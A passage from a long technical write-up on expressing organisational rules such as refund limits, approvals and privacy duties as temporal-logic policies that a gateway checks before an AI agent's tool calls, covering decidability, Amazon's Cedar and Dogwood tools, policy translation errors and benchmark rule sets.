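| First approval | Mara or Tomas |
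| Second approval | Mara or Tomas |

The refund needs two approvals, but if Mara or Tomas requests it, only the other can approve it. No permitted assignment of people to steps exists, although every step has somebody qualified to do it. If the customer requested the refund, it could go through because both supervisors could then approve it.

The shop could let Priya request refunds too. But if Mara makes the request, that refund still can't be completed. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) describes how to prevent this. Each time somebody takes on a step, the system solves the workflow satisfiability problem again, treating that person as the only one who may perform the step. The shop's software could then tell Mara to have Priya make the request.

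Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This holds even when the only constraints require different people for certain pairs of steps, because the problem is then the same as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, with steps as points and people as colours. However, the hard cases have many more steps than people. The shop's refund has four steps, so even with 20 employees there are only 20⁴, or 160,000, assignments to try.

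Longer workflows have too many possible assignments to check one by one. For constraints that require different people to perform different steps, Crampton and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2ᵏ(c + n²), for k steps, c constraints and n people. With 10 steps and 100 people, that is around ten million operations, compared with 10²⁰ possible assignments. Wang and Li show that an algorithm of this kind probably doesn't exist when constraints can depend on arbitrary relations between employees, as they would if the shop also forbade relatives from approving each other's refunds.

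They also ask whether the work can continue when people are absent. With the permissions in the table, the shop needs three supervisors and one warehouse worker. To cover any one absence, it needs four supervisors and two warehouse workers, assuming nobody can do both jobs.

### Which rule sets a program can decide

A monitor checks one trace, but an analysis of the rules has to consider every possible trace. For temporal logic without variables, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but known algorithms can take exponential time. The analysis is unlikely to be slow for a few short rules.

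First-order temporal logic is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for every formula. Researchers have looked for restricted versions that a program can decide. The best known is the *monodic* fragment, which *Monodic Temporal Resolution* credits to Hodkinson and colleagues. In a monodic formula, each part formed by applying a temporal operator to one condition, or by joining two conditions with an operator such as "since", may depend on at most one variable from outside that part.

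| Rule | Temporal part | Variables | Monodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | O≤15 verified(a) | a | Yes |
| R2 | O≤30 approved(c) | c | Yes |
| R2 with an approved amount | O≤30 approved(c, n) | c, n | No |
| R3 | O≤30 approved(c, s) | c, s | No |
| R5 | ¬withdrawn(a) S agreed(a, f, v) | a, f, v | No |

The details that made the shop's rules safer also take them outside the fragment.

*Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* explains that, besides being monodic, the rules must have a non-temporal part that belongs to a decidable logic, for example one with only two variables or one whose predicates each describe a single thing. If each predicate describes a single thing, two charges with the same description are interchangeable, so a program only has to track which of finitely many descriptions occur. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended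 Version)* (2024) states a decidability theorem for monodic formulas that also excludes equality. This is a second reason R3 fails, because it needs s ≠ t. These results don't cover time windows, which the shop's rules also use.

A cruder restriction is to fix the number of accounts, charges and employees. With three supervisors, "there is a supervisor who approved" becomes "Mara approved, or Tomas approved, or Dana approved", and no variables remain. If times are whole minutes, the time windows can also be written in ordinary temporal logic. Checking the restricted rules should expose many conflicts and dead ends, but a clean result applies only to a shop of that size.

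*Tether* tries to prove that one particular policy is safe, which can be possible even though the general problem is undecidable. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the shop still doesn't know whether the policy is safe.

### What Cedar's analysis proves, and why temporal rules lose it

An ordinary Cedar rule concerns a single request, so analyzing it doesn't require searching through traces. A compiler translates the rules into a formula for an SMT solver. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes using the solver to compare two sets of rules by looking for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such request exists and the sets are equivalent. The translation is sound and complete, so a reported guarantee covers every possible request and a reported problem is real. The analysis is also decidable, so an algorithm can always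 determine the answer.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the defects that its open-source tool finds within a set of rules:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | Another permit already allows everything this one allows |
| Impossible condition | A permit can never apply, for example because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum |
| Forbid override | A prohibition cancels everything that a permit allows |
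| Complete denial | The rules refuse every request of a certain kind |

The tool also reports whether a change allows more or fewer requests, which can be hard to judge by eye. In one AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An administrator then limits this exception to orders above 200 items. The rule now gives the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it previously refused, even though the added condition makes the rule longer and so makes it look stricter.

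A shop can also write a requirement as a Cedar policy, as *AutoCedar* (2026) suggests. To verify that no refund exceeds $10,000, it writes a policy that permits everything except refunds above that amount, then checks whether its real rules allow any request that this policy denies. Unlike testing, this check covers every possible refund, not just the ones somebody thought to try.

Cedar ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error. A `forbid` rule that reads the refund amount would therefore fail to block a request where that amount is missing. Cedar's validator helps prevent this by checking the rules against the tools' declared arguments.

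InfoQ reports that these analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and that Amazon gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Dogwood evaluates each temporal condition on the history and puts the result in a field of the request. Cedar then uses that field to make its decision.

Analysing the Cedar part alone can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule refuses a refund unless an identity check succeeded in the last 15 minutes, and another, written backwards by mistake, refuses it if a check succeeded in the last 20. Together they refuse every refund, because a check from the last 15 minutes is also from the last 20. An analysis given only two true-or-false fields would include the impossible case where a check succeeded in the last 15 minutes but not in the last 20, and would wrongly report that some refunds could pass.

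Part of the guarantee still holds if the shop writes all its temporal rules as `forbid` rules, because adding a prohibition can't allow a request that the other rules refuse. If analyzing the ordinary Cedar rules separately proves that they never allow a refund above $10,000, the full set doesn't allow one either. A proof that the ordinary rules *allow* some refund may not hold for the full set, since a temporal rule might forbid that refund.

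### Temporal assertions as regression tests

Analysing the rules doesn't show whether the agent can still do its job after the shop changes its model or prompt. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (Sheffler, 2025) uses temporal formulas as regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to find anything that has stopped working. The formulas refer to tool calls, so a difference in the wording of a reply doesn't make the test fail.

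The test system was a weather demonstration from Google, in which a main agent handed greetings and farewells to two other agents. In the notation used here, one assertion was

to_greeting → X (say_hello and X to_weather)

After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must say hello and the call after that must return control to the weather agent. Sheffler ran the same two-message script ten times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, and no run violated an assertion. When the greeting and farewell agents used Llama 3.2, a small model running on a laptop, three of ten runs violated an assertion. In the failure Sheffler describes, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself.

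The assertions caught real mistakes, but ten runs are too few to estimate reliably how often an agent fails. An agent that failed 25% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The models are also old, and greeting someone is much simpler than handling a refund.

The most useful assertions for the shop cover behavior a gateway can't enforce. For example, one might require the agent to either complete a supervisor-approved refund or explain the delay before the chat ends.

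The shop can also use recorded traces to test a change to the rules. Before tightening R2, it can run the new version on last month's legitimate refunds and review any that the rule would have refused. A trace is reliable only up to the first refusal, because the agent would have acted differently afterwards. From the same traces, the shop can count how often each rule's condition became true. The count for the fraud-flag rule would be zero, which would be a reason to look for the missing permit.

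## Translating a written policy into formal rules

All the checks so far start from a formula that somebody has to write from a document in ordinary English. A mistake in the translation can get past every later check, because the gateway, the solver and the auditor all use the same formula.

Suppose the invented shop's handbook also contains the sentence "No more than three refunds an hour without approval." A member of staff who isn't sure what it means can ask a colleague. A program needs the answers in advance:

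| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a refund? | Every attempt | Only a completed refund |
| Who gets three? | Each customer, across all her accounts | Each account |
| Which hour? | Any 60 minutes | An hour on the clock, such as 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Do approved refunds count toward the three? | Yes | No |

These four choices give 16 readings, even if we assume, as in R2, that an approval covers a single charge. AWS advises people who write policies for its translation tool to settle the first three by specifying whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, the time window, and the field that a count is tied to. The fourth choice arises because "without approval" could describe the refunds the shop counts or the way to get a fourth refund.

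The available data can make one reading of a policy easier to write as a rule than another. In AWS's bank example, a refund request names an account but not a customer, so a limit per account is easy to write. A limit per customer would require counting every refund in the session and assuming that the session serves only one customer.

The formal policy language can also influence how a translator interprets a written rule. Dogwood's time windows slide with the time of the request, and InfoQ lists windows tied to the clock among Dogwood's planned features. A translator writing in Dogwood will therefore tend to read "an hour" as any 60 minutes, even if the shop's manager meant the hour on the clock. This matters to customers because a limit of three refunds an hour, counted by the clock, lets somebody get three at 10:55 and three more at 11:05.

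### Two formulas and a trace

Here are two of the 16 readings as formulas. Both apply per account, use a sliding hour and count approved refunds. Write refund(a, c) for a request to refund charge c on account a. The first formula counts attempts:

refund(a, c) and A(a) > 3 → O≤30 approved(c)

A(a) is the number of refund requests on account a in the last 60 minutes, including the present one and any that failed. The second formula counts completed refunds:

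refund(a, c) and D(a) ≥ 3 → O≤30 approved(c)

D(a) is the number of refunds on account a that completed in the last 60 minutes. The 30-minute limit on approvals comes from R2, because the new sentence doesn't specify one.

The formulas disagree on this trace, in which nobody approves anything:

| Time | Request on account A17 | Result | A(a) | D(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Refund C21 | Completes | 1 | 0 |
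| 10:10 | Refund C22 | The card company rejects it | 2 | 1 |
| 10:20 | Refund C23 | Completes | 3 | 1 |
| 10:30 | Refund C24 | Depends on the formula | 4 | 2 |

The first formula refuses the refund at 10:30 because it is the fourth attempt, while the second allows it because the customer has received only two refunds. The second result is right if the manager wanted to limit how much money leaves the shop, but the first is right if she wanted to stop people from requesting refunds on one charge after another until one succeeds.

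The two formulas also need different comparison signs to express "no more than three", which allows the third refund but not the fourth. A(a) counts attempts, including the present request, so the first formula needs > 3. D(a) counts completed refunds, which exclude the present request, so the second needs ≥ 3. If a developer replaces A(a) with D(a) in the first formula but keeps > 3, the fourth refund passes and the fifth is the first to need approval. If she replaces D(a) with A(a) in the second but keeps ≥ 3, the shop refuses the third refund.

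Mixing "and" and "or" in one rule can also make it ambiguous. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a guide to an earlier version of the tool, warns against rules of the form "A or B and C" and recommends brackets. The shop might have a rule such as "Refund the postage if the parcel was late or damaged and a supervisor agrees." If a parcel was late but undamaged, only one reading of this rule requires a supervisor's agreement.

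### Amazon's authoring process

In August 2026 Amazon extended its translation tool, Policy Authoring, to temporal rules. A company supplies a policy document and a description of its agent's tools, with their names, arguments and results. According to AWS, the tool then works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into single rules, because one clause in a handbook often contains several.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express, such as a demand for sound professional judgment.
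3. It translates the remaining rules into Dogwood.
4. It runs the Dogwood compiler on each translation. If the compiler rejects one, the tool translates the rule again with the error messages in view, up to a fixed number of times.

The company receives each compiled policy next to its source sentence, along with a list of the rules that the tool set aside. Setting these rules aside before translation is sensible because a model that had to translate every sentence might turn a vague one into a precise policy that compiles but enforces something the company didn't intend.

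The first step can introduce errors of its own. In one AWS example, a sentence allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC and only up to $2,500. The tool correctly keeps both conditions in a single `permit`. If it had written a separate `permit` for each condition, a $10,000 refund at noon would pass under the first and a $2,000 refund at midnight under the second, because Dogwood needs only one applicable `permit`. Splitting the sentence into two `forbid` rules would have been harmless.

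AWS's examples are inconsistent about when to use `permit` and when to use `forbid`. According to the post, a rule that grants something becomes a `permit` and a rule that limits something becomes a `forbid`. Yet the tool turned "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" into a `permit`. As with refunds, a broader `permit` would bypass that condition, and the tool might produce one if the bank's document also contained "Customers may move money between their own accounts".

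The tool also has to select one reading when the text is ambiguous. Another of the bank's rules limits "the total amount transferred" in 12 hours but doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The tool counted all attempted transfers, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. None of the four steps includes checking the intended meaning with the policy's author. The tool would presumably translate the shop's sentence about three refunds into one of the 16 formulas, and that formula would compile.

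Neither the post nor the guide reports how often the translations are correct. A company that wants to know has to measure it, for example by translating 50 rules whose meaning it has already settled and comparing their verdicts on a set of traces with the expected ones.

AWS also uses Cedar Analysis to check ordinary Cedar rules as they are written. That analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions, so the rules that are hardest to translate get fewer checks.

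### A policy that compiles can still be wrong

The compiler checks that a policy follows Dogwood's grammar and that every name in it exists in the tool description. AWS acknowledges that these checks don't confirm that the policy means what its author intended.

AWS's private-bank post contains examples of both kinds of error. The details below come from a copy republished by HKU SPACE, a continuing-education school in Hong Kong, so the copying may have introduced some of the errors. AWS lists the post on its blog, with a summary that mentions capping financial exposure. Nothing in the copy suggests that Policy Authoring wrote these policies.

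One policy, meant to stop the agent from selling a security at a loss after buying it, has an extra closing brace and would not compile.

The policy for the $60,000 limit on trades is harder to classify. It appears to add up the `cost` field of requests to `get_market_price`, the tool that looks up prices. AWS doesn't list that tool's arguments, so it's unclear whether the policy would compile. If the tool has no `cost` argument, the policy fails to compile because the name doesn't exist, and if it has one, the policy compiles but limits the wrong thing. The expected results beside the policy include refusing a $30,000 trade after $37,000 of earlier trades, but the printed rule doesn't take trades into account. AWS's documentation has a very similar policy for transfers that correctly sums the transfers' own amounts, so the mistake is more likely to be a slip than a limitation of the language.

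A third policy compiles or fails for no reason to do with its meaning, because all its names can be right while its logic is backwards. Its purpose is to take away the agent's ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor. Leaving out the list of actions, the copy has

```
permit ( ... )
unless temporal {
    formerly within 15m AgentCore::Action::"interact_advisor"::response{
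        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

This permits a trade *unless* the advisor was in contact during the last 15 minutes:

| Last contact with the advisor | AWS's expected result for a trade | Result of this policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes ago | Allowed | Refused |
| 20 minutes ago | Refused | Allowed |

Changing `unless` to `when` fixes the rule, as does changing `permit` to `forbid` if another rule permits trades in general. Both `unless` and `when` are valid in the language, so a compiler won't flag the mistake. Someone who skims the policy next to its description could also miss it, because the advisor, the 15 minutes and the trading tool all appear as expected. Running the policy on the two cases in the table would expose the mistake.

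Sometimes even the English versions of a rule differ. The same post's list of requirements sets the maximum age of a market price at one minute, but the policy and the sentence introducing it both give 30 seconds. Checking the formula alone cannot show which limit the compliance team wanted.

### Testing and proving a translation

Some researchers translate policies into ordinary program code instead of temporal formulas. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM compile a policy document into guard code for each tool before deployment. The guard runs before every call to its tool. They tested the method on τ-bench's airline domain and describe the results as preliminary.

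Developers can test such a guard like any other program. Four quick refunds on one account would show whether it refuses the third by mistake, and a missing field would cause an error during testing rather than while serving a customer. But the tests need expected answers. If the same language model writes both the guard and the tests from the same sentence, it may count failed refunds in both. The guard would then pass every test even though the manager meant completed refunds.

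Kamath and colleagues reported 100% conformance for retail formulas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that a model can write rules that Agent-C's solver can use, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules are right. If conformance was measured against the model's own formulas, Agent-C's design guarantees 100% even when those formulas misread the policy. If it was measured against the researchers' formulas, the result would show that the model's formulas allowed nothing in those runs that the researchers' formulas forbade. Either way, the model's rules could be too strict, because rules that refused every call would also score 100%.

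A more informative test would compare the two sets of formulas directly, using a solver to look for a short trace that one set allows and the other forbids. This would find a missing condition or a wrong comparison sign in either set, but not a gap that both share. For instance, if the model copied the researchers' rule that a refund may go to anything with "gift_card" in its ID, both sets would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card, and the comparison would miss the error.

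Bhat and colleagues go further in interwhen, which uses Lean proofs for its verifiers. Unlike tests, a proof covers every input, including combinations that nobody thought to try, so it can rule out a program that counts correctly up to 100 refunds and then fails. But a proof needs a formal statement to prove, and that statement is itself a translation of the policy. If it defines the limit in terms of attempts, Lean can confirm that a program counts attempts correctly, but the customer at 10:30 still won't get the refund that the manager would have allowed.

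### Comparing two translations

A misreading is easier to notice if two translations of the same text can disagree. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use this idea to create tests for agents that have to follow long procedural manuals. Their system divides a manual into linked passages, picks a few of them, and has a language model invent a scenario with specific names and quantities. From the same passages, a model separately produces two things:

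- a list of checks on the agent's trace, such as "look up the stock before sending someone to the warehouse"
- a *world model*, which describes when each tool may run and what it changes.

An SMT solver compares the checks with the world model on all traces up to a fixed length. It searches for a trace that passes every check but violates the world model. Finding one means that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. The solver also searches for a trace that the world model permits but that fails exactly one check. Such a trace identifies the check to examine, which may be too strict, although the world model may instead be too permissive.

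In one scenario, an employee wants a monitor that is in stock, so the agent must not order a new one. Suppose the model omits a check for this, but the world model includes the restriction. The solver then finds a trace in which the agent orders a monitor anyway and passes every check. The system uses that trace to repair the checks or the world model and runs the comparison again. A person steps in only if the repairs fail.

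Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages, which shows the method can handle long documents. But the number of tasks that survive the comparison doesn't measure how many interpret their manual correctly, and Anand and colleagues don't treat the world model as the truth.

On the shop's sentence, the comparison would work well if the checks counted attempts and the world model counted completed refunds. The solver could find the trace with the rejected refund of C22. Some other differences are harder to expose:

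- The two formulas first disagree at the fourth refund request, so a search limited to traces of three calls finds nothing.
- The checks apply to one scenario. If the customer in it has only one account, limits per customer and per account give the same verdicts.
- A trace in MANTRA lists tool calls and arguments without times. It can't distinguish a sliding hour from a clock hour unless the scenario or the world model includes the time as data.

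Comparing two translations of a policy can't detect a misreading that both share. Generating the translations separately helps catch random slips, such as a forgotten condition, because both are unlikely to contain the same slip. It helps much less with an ambiguous sentence, because the same wording tends to produce the same reading in both.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model reads the shop's sentence as being about attempts 90% of the time, and the manager meant completed refunds. Suppose also that the two translations are independent:

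| Checks | World model | Share of cases | Does the solver find a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Attempts | 81% | No |
| One of each | One of each | 18% | Yes |
| Completed | Completed | 1% | No |

The two translations agree in 82% of cases, and both are wrong in nearly 99% of those. Agreement is therefore evidence of how the model usually translates the sentence, not of what the manager meant.

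The 18% of cases where the translations disagree are valuable because they reveal that the sentence has two plausible readings. An automatic repair that changes one translation to match the other can lose this information. That loss may be acceptable for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, since automatic repair needs few people. A shop with 40 rules about money should send the disagreement to whoever wrote the rule.

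### Reading traces instead of formulas

AWS leaves the final judgment to the policy document's owner, who can read each formula next to the sentence it translates. This works for catching a wrong amount or a missing tool, but it is a poor way to catch an ambiguity, because the owner already knows what she meant by "refund" and is likely to read the formula the same way. Many managers also can't read Dogwood.

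She can, however, decide whether a particular customer should get a refund. The shop could show her short traces on which the candidate readings give different verdicts, without telling her which reading the translator chose. For the sentence about three refunds, one trace is enough for each of the four choices. In every row, the customer has made three refund requests and now makes a fourth, without approval:

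| Earlier requests | Fourth request | If the answer is "refuse" | If the answer is "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 and 10:20 complete; 10:30 fails | 10:40 | Attempts count | Only completed refunds count |
| Two complete on account A17 and one on A22, both hers, from 10:10 to 10:30 | 10:40, on A22 | The limit is per customer | The limit is per account |
| 10:40, 10:45 and 10:50 complete | 11:05 | Any 60 minutes | The hour on the clock |
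| 10:10 completes with approval; 10:20 and 10:30 complete without | 10:40 | Approved refunds count | They don't count |

Unless otherwise noted in the row, all the requests concern one account, fall within one clock hour and lead to completed refunds. Each verdict therefore depends on only one choice, and the four answers together identify one of the 16 readings. A fifth trace, with four completed refunds on one account between 10:10 and 10:40 and no approvals, tests the boundary. The third request should pass and the fourth should fail under all 16 readings, so any other result means the formula is wrong and can be fixed without asking the manager.

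A solver can generate these traces by taking two candidate formulas and searching for a trace that satisfies one but violates the other, much as MANTRA does with its checks and world model. The shortest such trace is usually the easiest to judge. The candidate formulas can come from running the translation several times or from a list of common policy ambiguities.

The answers are worth keeping because, if the shop later translates the handbook again with a newer model, it can run the new formulas on the same traces and see whether any verdict has changed. A related Amazon product, which checks a language model's answers against a policy, already uses similar examples. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a process that starts from tests customers have written in ordinary language and uses them to improve a policy.

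Traces can only distinguish between interpretations of the policy that a person or model has thought of. The four rows above all involve a single customer, so they can't show whether the manager meant the limit of three refunds an hour to apply to the whole shop. A trace in which four customers each request one refund in the same hour would show this.

Two reviewers may also disagree. The finance manager may refuse the 11:05 request while the head of customer service allows it, and each may have assumed for years that her reading of the handbook was correct. A better translator could not resolve the disagreement, because the sentence never had one agreed meaning. The two managers have to choose a rule and rewrite the handbook, perhaps as "In any 60 minutes, the agent may attempt up to three refunds on an account. Every further attempt needs a supervisor's approval of that charge within the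 previous 30 minutes."

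## Which organisational rules can be expressed

Even a sentence with one agreed meaning may have no formula that a gateway can enforce. R1 to R6 all have such a formula, but we invented them to illustrate the logic. Rules that other people wrote for their own purposes are a better test.

The table below sorts 19 such rules: nine from τ-bench's retail policy, eight from its airline policy and two from DoorDash's instructions for returns. The selection and the sorting are our own. Each rule gets the weakest kind of language in which a gateway could check it:

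- *Single call*: the arguments of the proposed call settle the matter.
- *Record lookup*: the gateway also has to read the company's records.
- *Past order*: something must have happened earlier in the conversation.
- *Time window*: it must have happened recently enough.
- *Variables*: it must have concerned the same customer, order or change.
- *Totals*: the rule counts or adds up earlier events.
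- *None*: no condition of these kinds settles it.

| Rule | Policy | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else | Retail | Past order |
| Help only one customer per conversation | Retail | Variables |
| List the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" first | Retail | Variables |
| Accept only "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake" as a reason to cancel | Retail | Single call |
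| Cancel an order only while it is pending | Retail | Record lookup |
| Change the items in a pending order only once | Retail | Record lookup |
| Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Retail | Record lookup |
| Refund a cancelled order in 5 to 7 business days, or at once if the customer paid by gift card | Retail | None |
| Give no subjective recommendations | Retail | None |
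| Book at most five passengers on a reservation | Airline | Single call |
| Take payment only from methods in the customer's profile | Airline | Record lookup |
| Do not change the flights on a basic economy ticket | Airline | Record lookup |
| Do not cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking | Airline | Record lookup |
| Add checked bags on request, but never remove them | Airline | Record lookup |
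| Ask whether the customer wants travel insurance | Airline | Past order |
| Give compensation only if the customer complains and asks for it | Airline | Past order |
| Transfer the customer to a human only if the request is beyond the agent's powers | Airline | None |
| Accept only one return request per order | DoorDash | Record lookup |
| Report a whole return at once, not item by item | DoorDash | Record lookup |

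Nine of the 19 rules need a record lookup, two need only the call itself, three need the order of past events, and two need variables. Three fit no category. No rule needs a time window or a total.

When either the records or the history could settle a rule, we counted it as a record lookup. For example, τ-bench gives an order the status "pending (items modified)" after the first change, so the record shows whether the agent may make another. We counted the 24-hour rule as a record lookup rather than a time window because the reservation stores the booking time, and the customer may have booked in another conversation. That rule also has an exception for insured customers with a health or weather reason, but the airline has only the customer's word for the reason.

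Of the 19 rules, 11 need no temporal logic, and "once" without a time limit is enough for the other five that a gateway can check. Experiments on τ-bench therefore test record lookups and simple ordering, and provide almost no evidence about expiring approvals or cumulative refunds. The airline policy gives a single current time for the whole conversation, so an identity check could never become too old. Rules with time windows exist elsewhere, such as the five-minute idle limit in European payment law.

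Someone else might sort a few rows differently. Three of them (the explicit "yes", the insurance question and the request for compensation) also depend on a component that converts chat into events. The table treats each rule separately, but rules sometimes conflict. *SABER* (2025), an audit of τ-bench, found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, as well as retail tasks where the customer's instructions are to "pay with the credit card" when several cards are on file.

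### Amazon's four reasons

Amazon's translation tool leaves some rules untranslated, and AWS gives four reasons why. The examples in the first column come from AWS's fictional bank, and we wrote the substitutes.

| Rule | AWS's reason | Nearest enforceable rule | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | It isn't about an action | Refuse a transfer that would overdraw the account | Every other way to harm the customer |
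| Redact a Social Security number before storing a note | It asks for an action instead of a verdict | Refuse to store a note that contains one | The note, if the agent doesn't try again |
| No wire transfers on weekends or US federal bank holidays | Dogwood can't express it | Refuse transfers on a fixed list of dates | Protection from the day the list runs out |
| At most ten transfers per customer per day, across all sessions | AgentCore checks one session at a time | Keep the count in the bank's database | Nothing, if the database updates the count and makes the transfer together |

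No product could enforce the first rule on its own. A formula can contain a predicate best_interest(k) for a call k, but nobody can write a program that computes it. AWS recommends putting such a requirement in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. A company could also have a person or a second model supply the value. The formula would then be easy to enforce, but the correctness of the result would depend entirely on that person's or model's judgement.

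Temporal logic can express the rule that no stored note contains a Social Security number, but a gateway that can only allow or refuse calls cannot redact the number from a note. In Hublet and colleagues' terms, a gateway with more powers could suppress the original call and cause a redacted one in its place. But the same kind of call would then be both suppressable and causable, a case their termination proof does not cover. It is simpler to put the redaction in the tool that stores the note.

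The other two are limits of Amazon's product. A formula can use a predicate holiday(d) as easily as any other, but Dogwood has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar. Its date support covers points in time, offsets and differences, so the bank could list a year's 52 weekends and 11 federal holidays one by one. Somebody would have to extend the list every December, or the rule would lapse on 1 January without any error. The list also needs a time zone, because 20:00 on a Friday in New York is already Saturday in UTC.

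The limit on a customer's transfers fails only because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session. According to AWS, temporal policies also don't control requests from a gateway to an agent's runtime in a different account or region, so a company with separate European and American systems couldn't cover both with one rule.

### Duties to act later

Suppose the shop promises a refund within 14 days after a returned item arrives. With the window in days, the formula is

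G ∀o (returned(o) → F≤14d refunded(o))

As with other deadlines, a monitor can report a late refund, but a gateway can't make anyone pay it. Dogwood can't express this duty because its time windows cover only past events, although InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen as a planned feature.

The shop can often turn such a duty into a condition on something else that the agent wants to do. For example, the gateway can refuse to close a return case until the refund has completed:

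close(o) → O refunded(o)

The table includes the airline's insurance question on the same basis, because a gateway can refuse a booking until the agent has asked it. A condition on closing a return case doesn't enforce the deadline, so if nobody tries to close the case, the customer can wait for months without any violation. A scheduled program that lists every return older than 12 days would catch these delays.

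Real laws contain duties that can fall on either side of the action. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US law on financial privacy, requires a bank to notify a customer when it discloses her personal information to an outside company. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, write this as a formula in which the notice may come before the disclosure or up to 30 days after it. Leaving out the conditions on who the parties are, it is

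disclose(q, p) → (O notice(q, p) or F≤30d notice(q, p))

where q is the customer and p the outside company. If the bank hasn't yet sent a notice, a gateway can't tell at the moment of disclosure whether the disclosure will turn out to be lawful. The safe substitute keeps only the first half and demands the notice beforehand. It never allows an unlawful disclosure, but it takes away the 30 days that the law gives the bank.

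### What the agent tells customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow.

The chatbot only wrote a message, so a gateway would have had no call to refuse. A company could send every message through the gateway as a call, `send_message(text)`, but the gateway would then have to check whether the text is true, and a formula can't interpret natural language.

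One substitute is to stop the model from writing the risky sentences itself. The agent calls a tool such as `quote_policy(topic)`, which inserts wording that the company's lawyers have approved, and the gateway refuses any other message containing an amount or a number of days, which a simple pattern can detect. The agent then sounds stiff whenever it talks about money, and some false promises still get through because they contain no number, such as "You can sort out the discount when you're back."

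### Managers' discretion

Many refund policies end with a sentence like "A supervisor may make an exception in special circumstances." If the shop normally refuses refunds after 30 days, the formula for this is

late_refund(o) → ∃s O waived(o, s)

where s is a supervisor. It checks that somebody made an exception, but the words "in special circumstances" have disappeared. The shop can require a reason from a fixed list and limit how many exceptions each supervisor makes in a month. Both leave a record for an auditor. Neither prevents a supervisor from choosing "other" for a friend, and a monthly limit can refuse the customer who most deserves an exception because she asked on the 30th.

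The shop presumably gave supervisors discretion because it couldn't list the deserving cases in advance. Removing that discretion would make the rule easy to check, but a formula would need a list of those cases.

### Treating like customers alike

Suppose Ann and Ben each bring back the same kind of kettle, 20 days after buying it and in the same condition. The agent refunds Ann and tells Ben he is too late. Both conversations comply with R1 to R6, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them.

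A formula that is checked against one trace at a time cannot require equal treatment. If Ann and Ben ask for refunds on the same kettle in the same circumstances, and only Ann gets one, the shop has treated them unequally. But the formula has to accept Ann's trace, because a shop that refunds every such customer treats them all alike, and it has to accept Ben's because the same is true of a shop that refuses them all. It therefore also accepts the shop that refunded Ann and refused Ben.

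Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule divides traces into good and bad ones, while a hyperproperty divides whole systems, each represented by the set of all the traces it could produce. Write π and π′ for two of the shop's traces. Then the requirement is

∀π ∀π′ (alike(π, π′) → (refunded(π) ↔ refunded(π′)))

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. This is precise except for alike(π, π′). Somebody has to decide whether customers are still alike if one of them spends ten times as much at the shop, and that is a question of fairness.

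If all the shop's conversations go into one log, part of the requirement becomes an ordinary rule about the past. Let the agent turn down a refund by calling a tool, and let f be the facts that ought to matter, such as the product, its age and its condition. The rule is then

decline(o, f) → ¬∃p O refunded(p, f)

where p is any earlier order. The gateway would stop the agent from turning Ben down, because Ann's refund has the same f. However, one mistaken refund would then bind the shop in every later case, and customers whom the agent turned down before Ann get nothing. The rule also compares only customers who actually came, whereas the hyperproperty covers what the shop would have done for others. In AgentCore it wouldn't work at all, since Ann's refund is in another session.

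A better way to get equal treatment is to have a fixed program decide from f alone and have the gateway refuse any call that differs from the program's answer. Two customers with the same f then always get the same result. But the program cannot allow for a supervisor's exceptions or consider any fact that its author left out of f.

### How far researchers have formalised real law

The largest attempt to write real regulations in temporal logic comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The rules concern privacy, not refunds, but have a similar form. They permit an organisation to send information if certain conditions hold, often including earlier consent. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) builds on earlier work that expressed all the clauses on sending information in two US laws, GLBA and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability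 Act (HIPAA), which protects medical information. HIPAA has 84 such clauses.

Garg and colleagues' logic allows predicates that no program can compute. HIPAA lets a hospital send a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, so the formula contains a predicate for that belief. They call such predicates *subjective* and leave them to a person. A program evaluates the *objective* ones from the log or other data.

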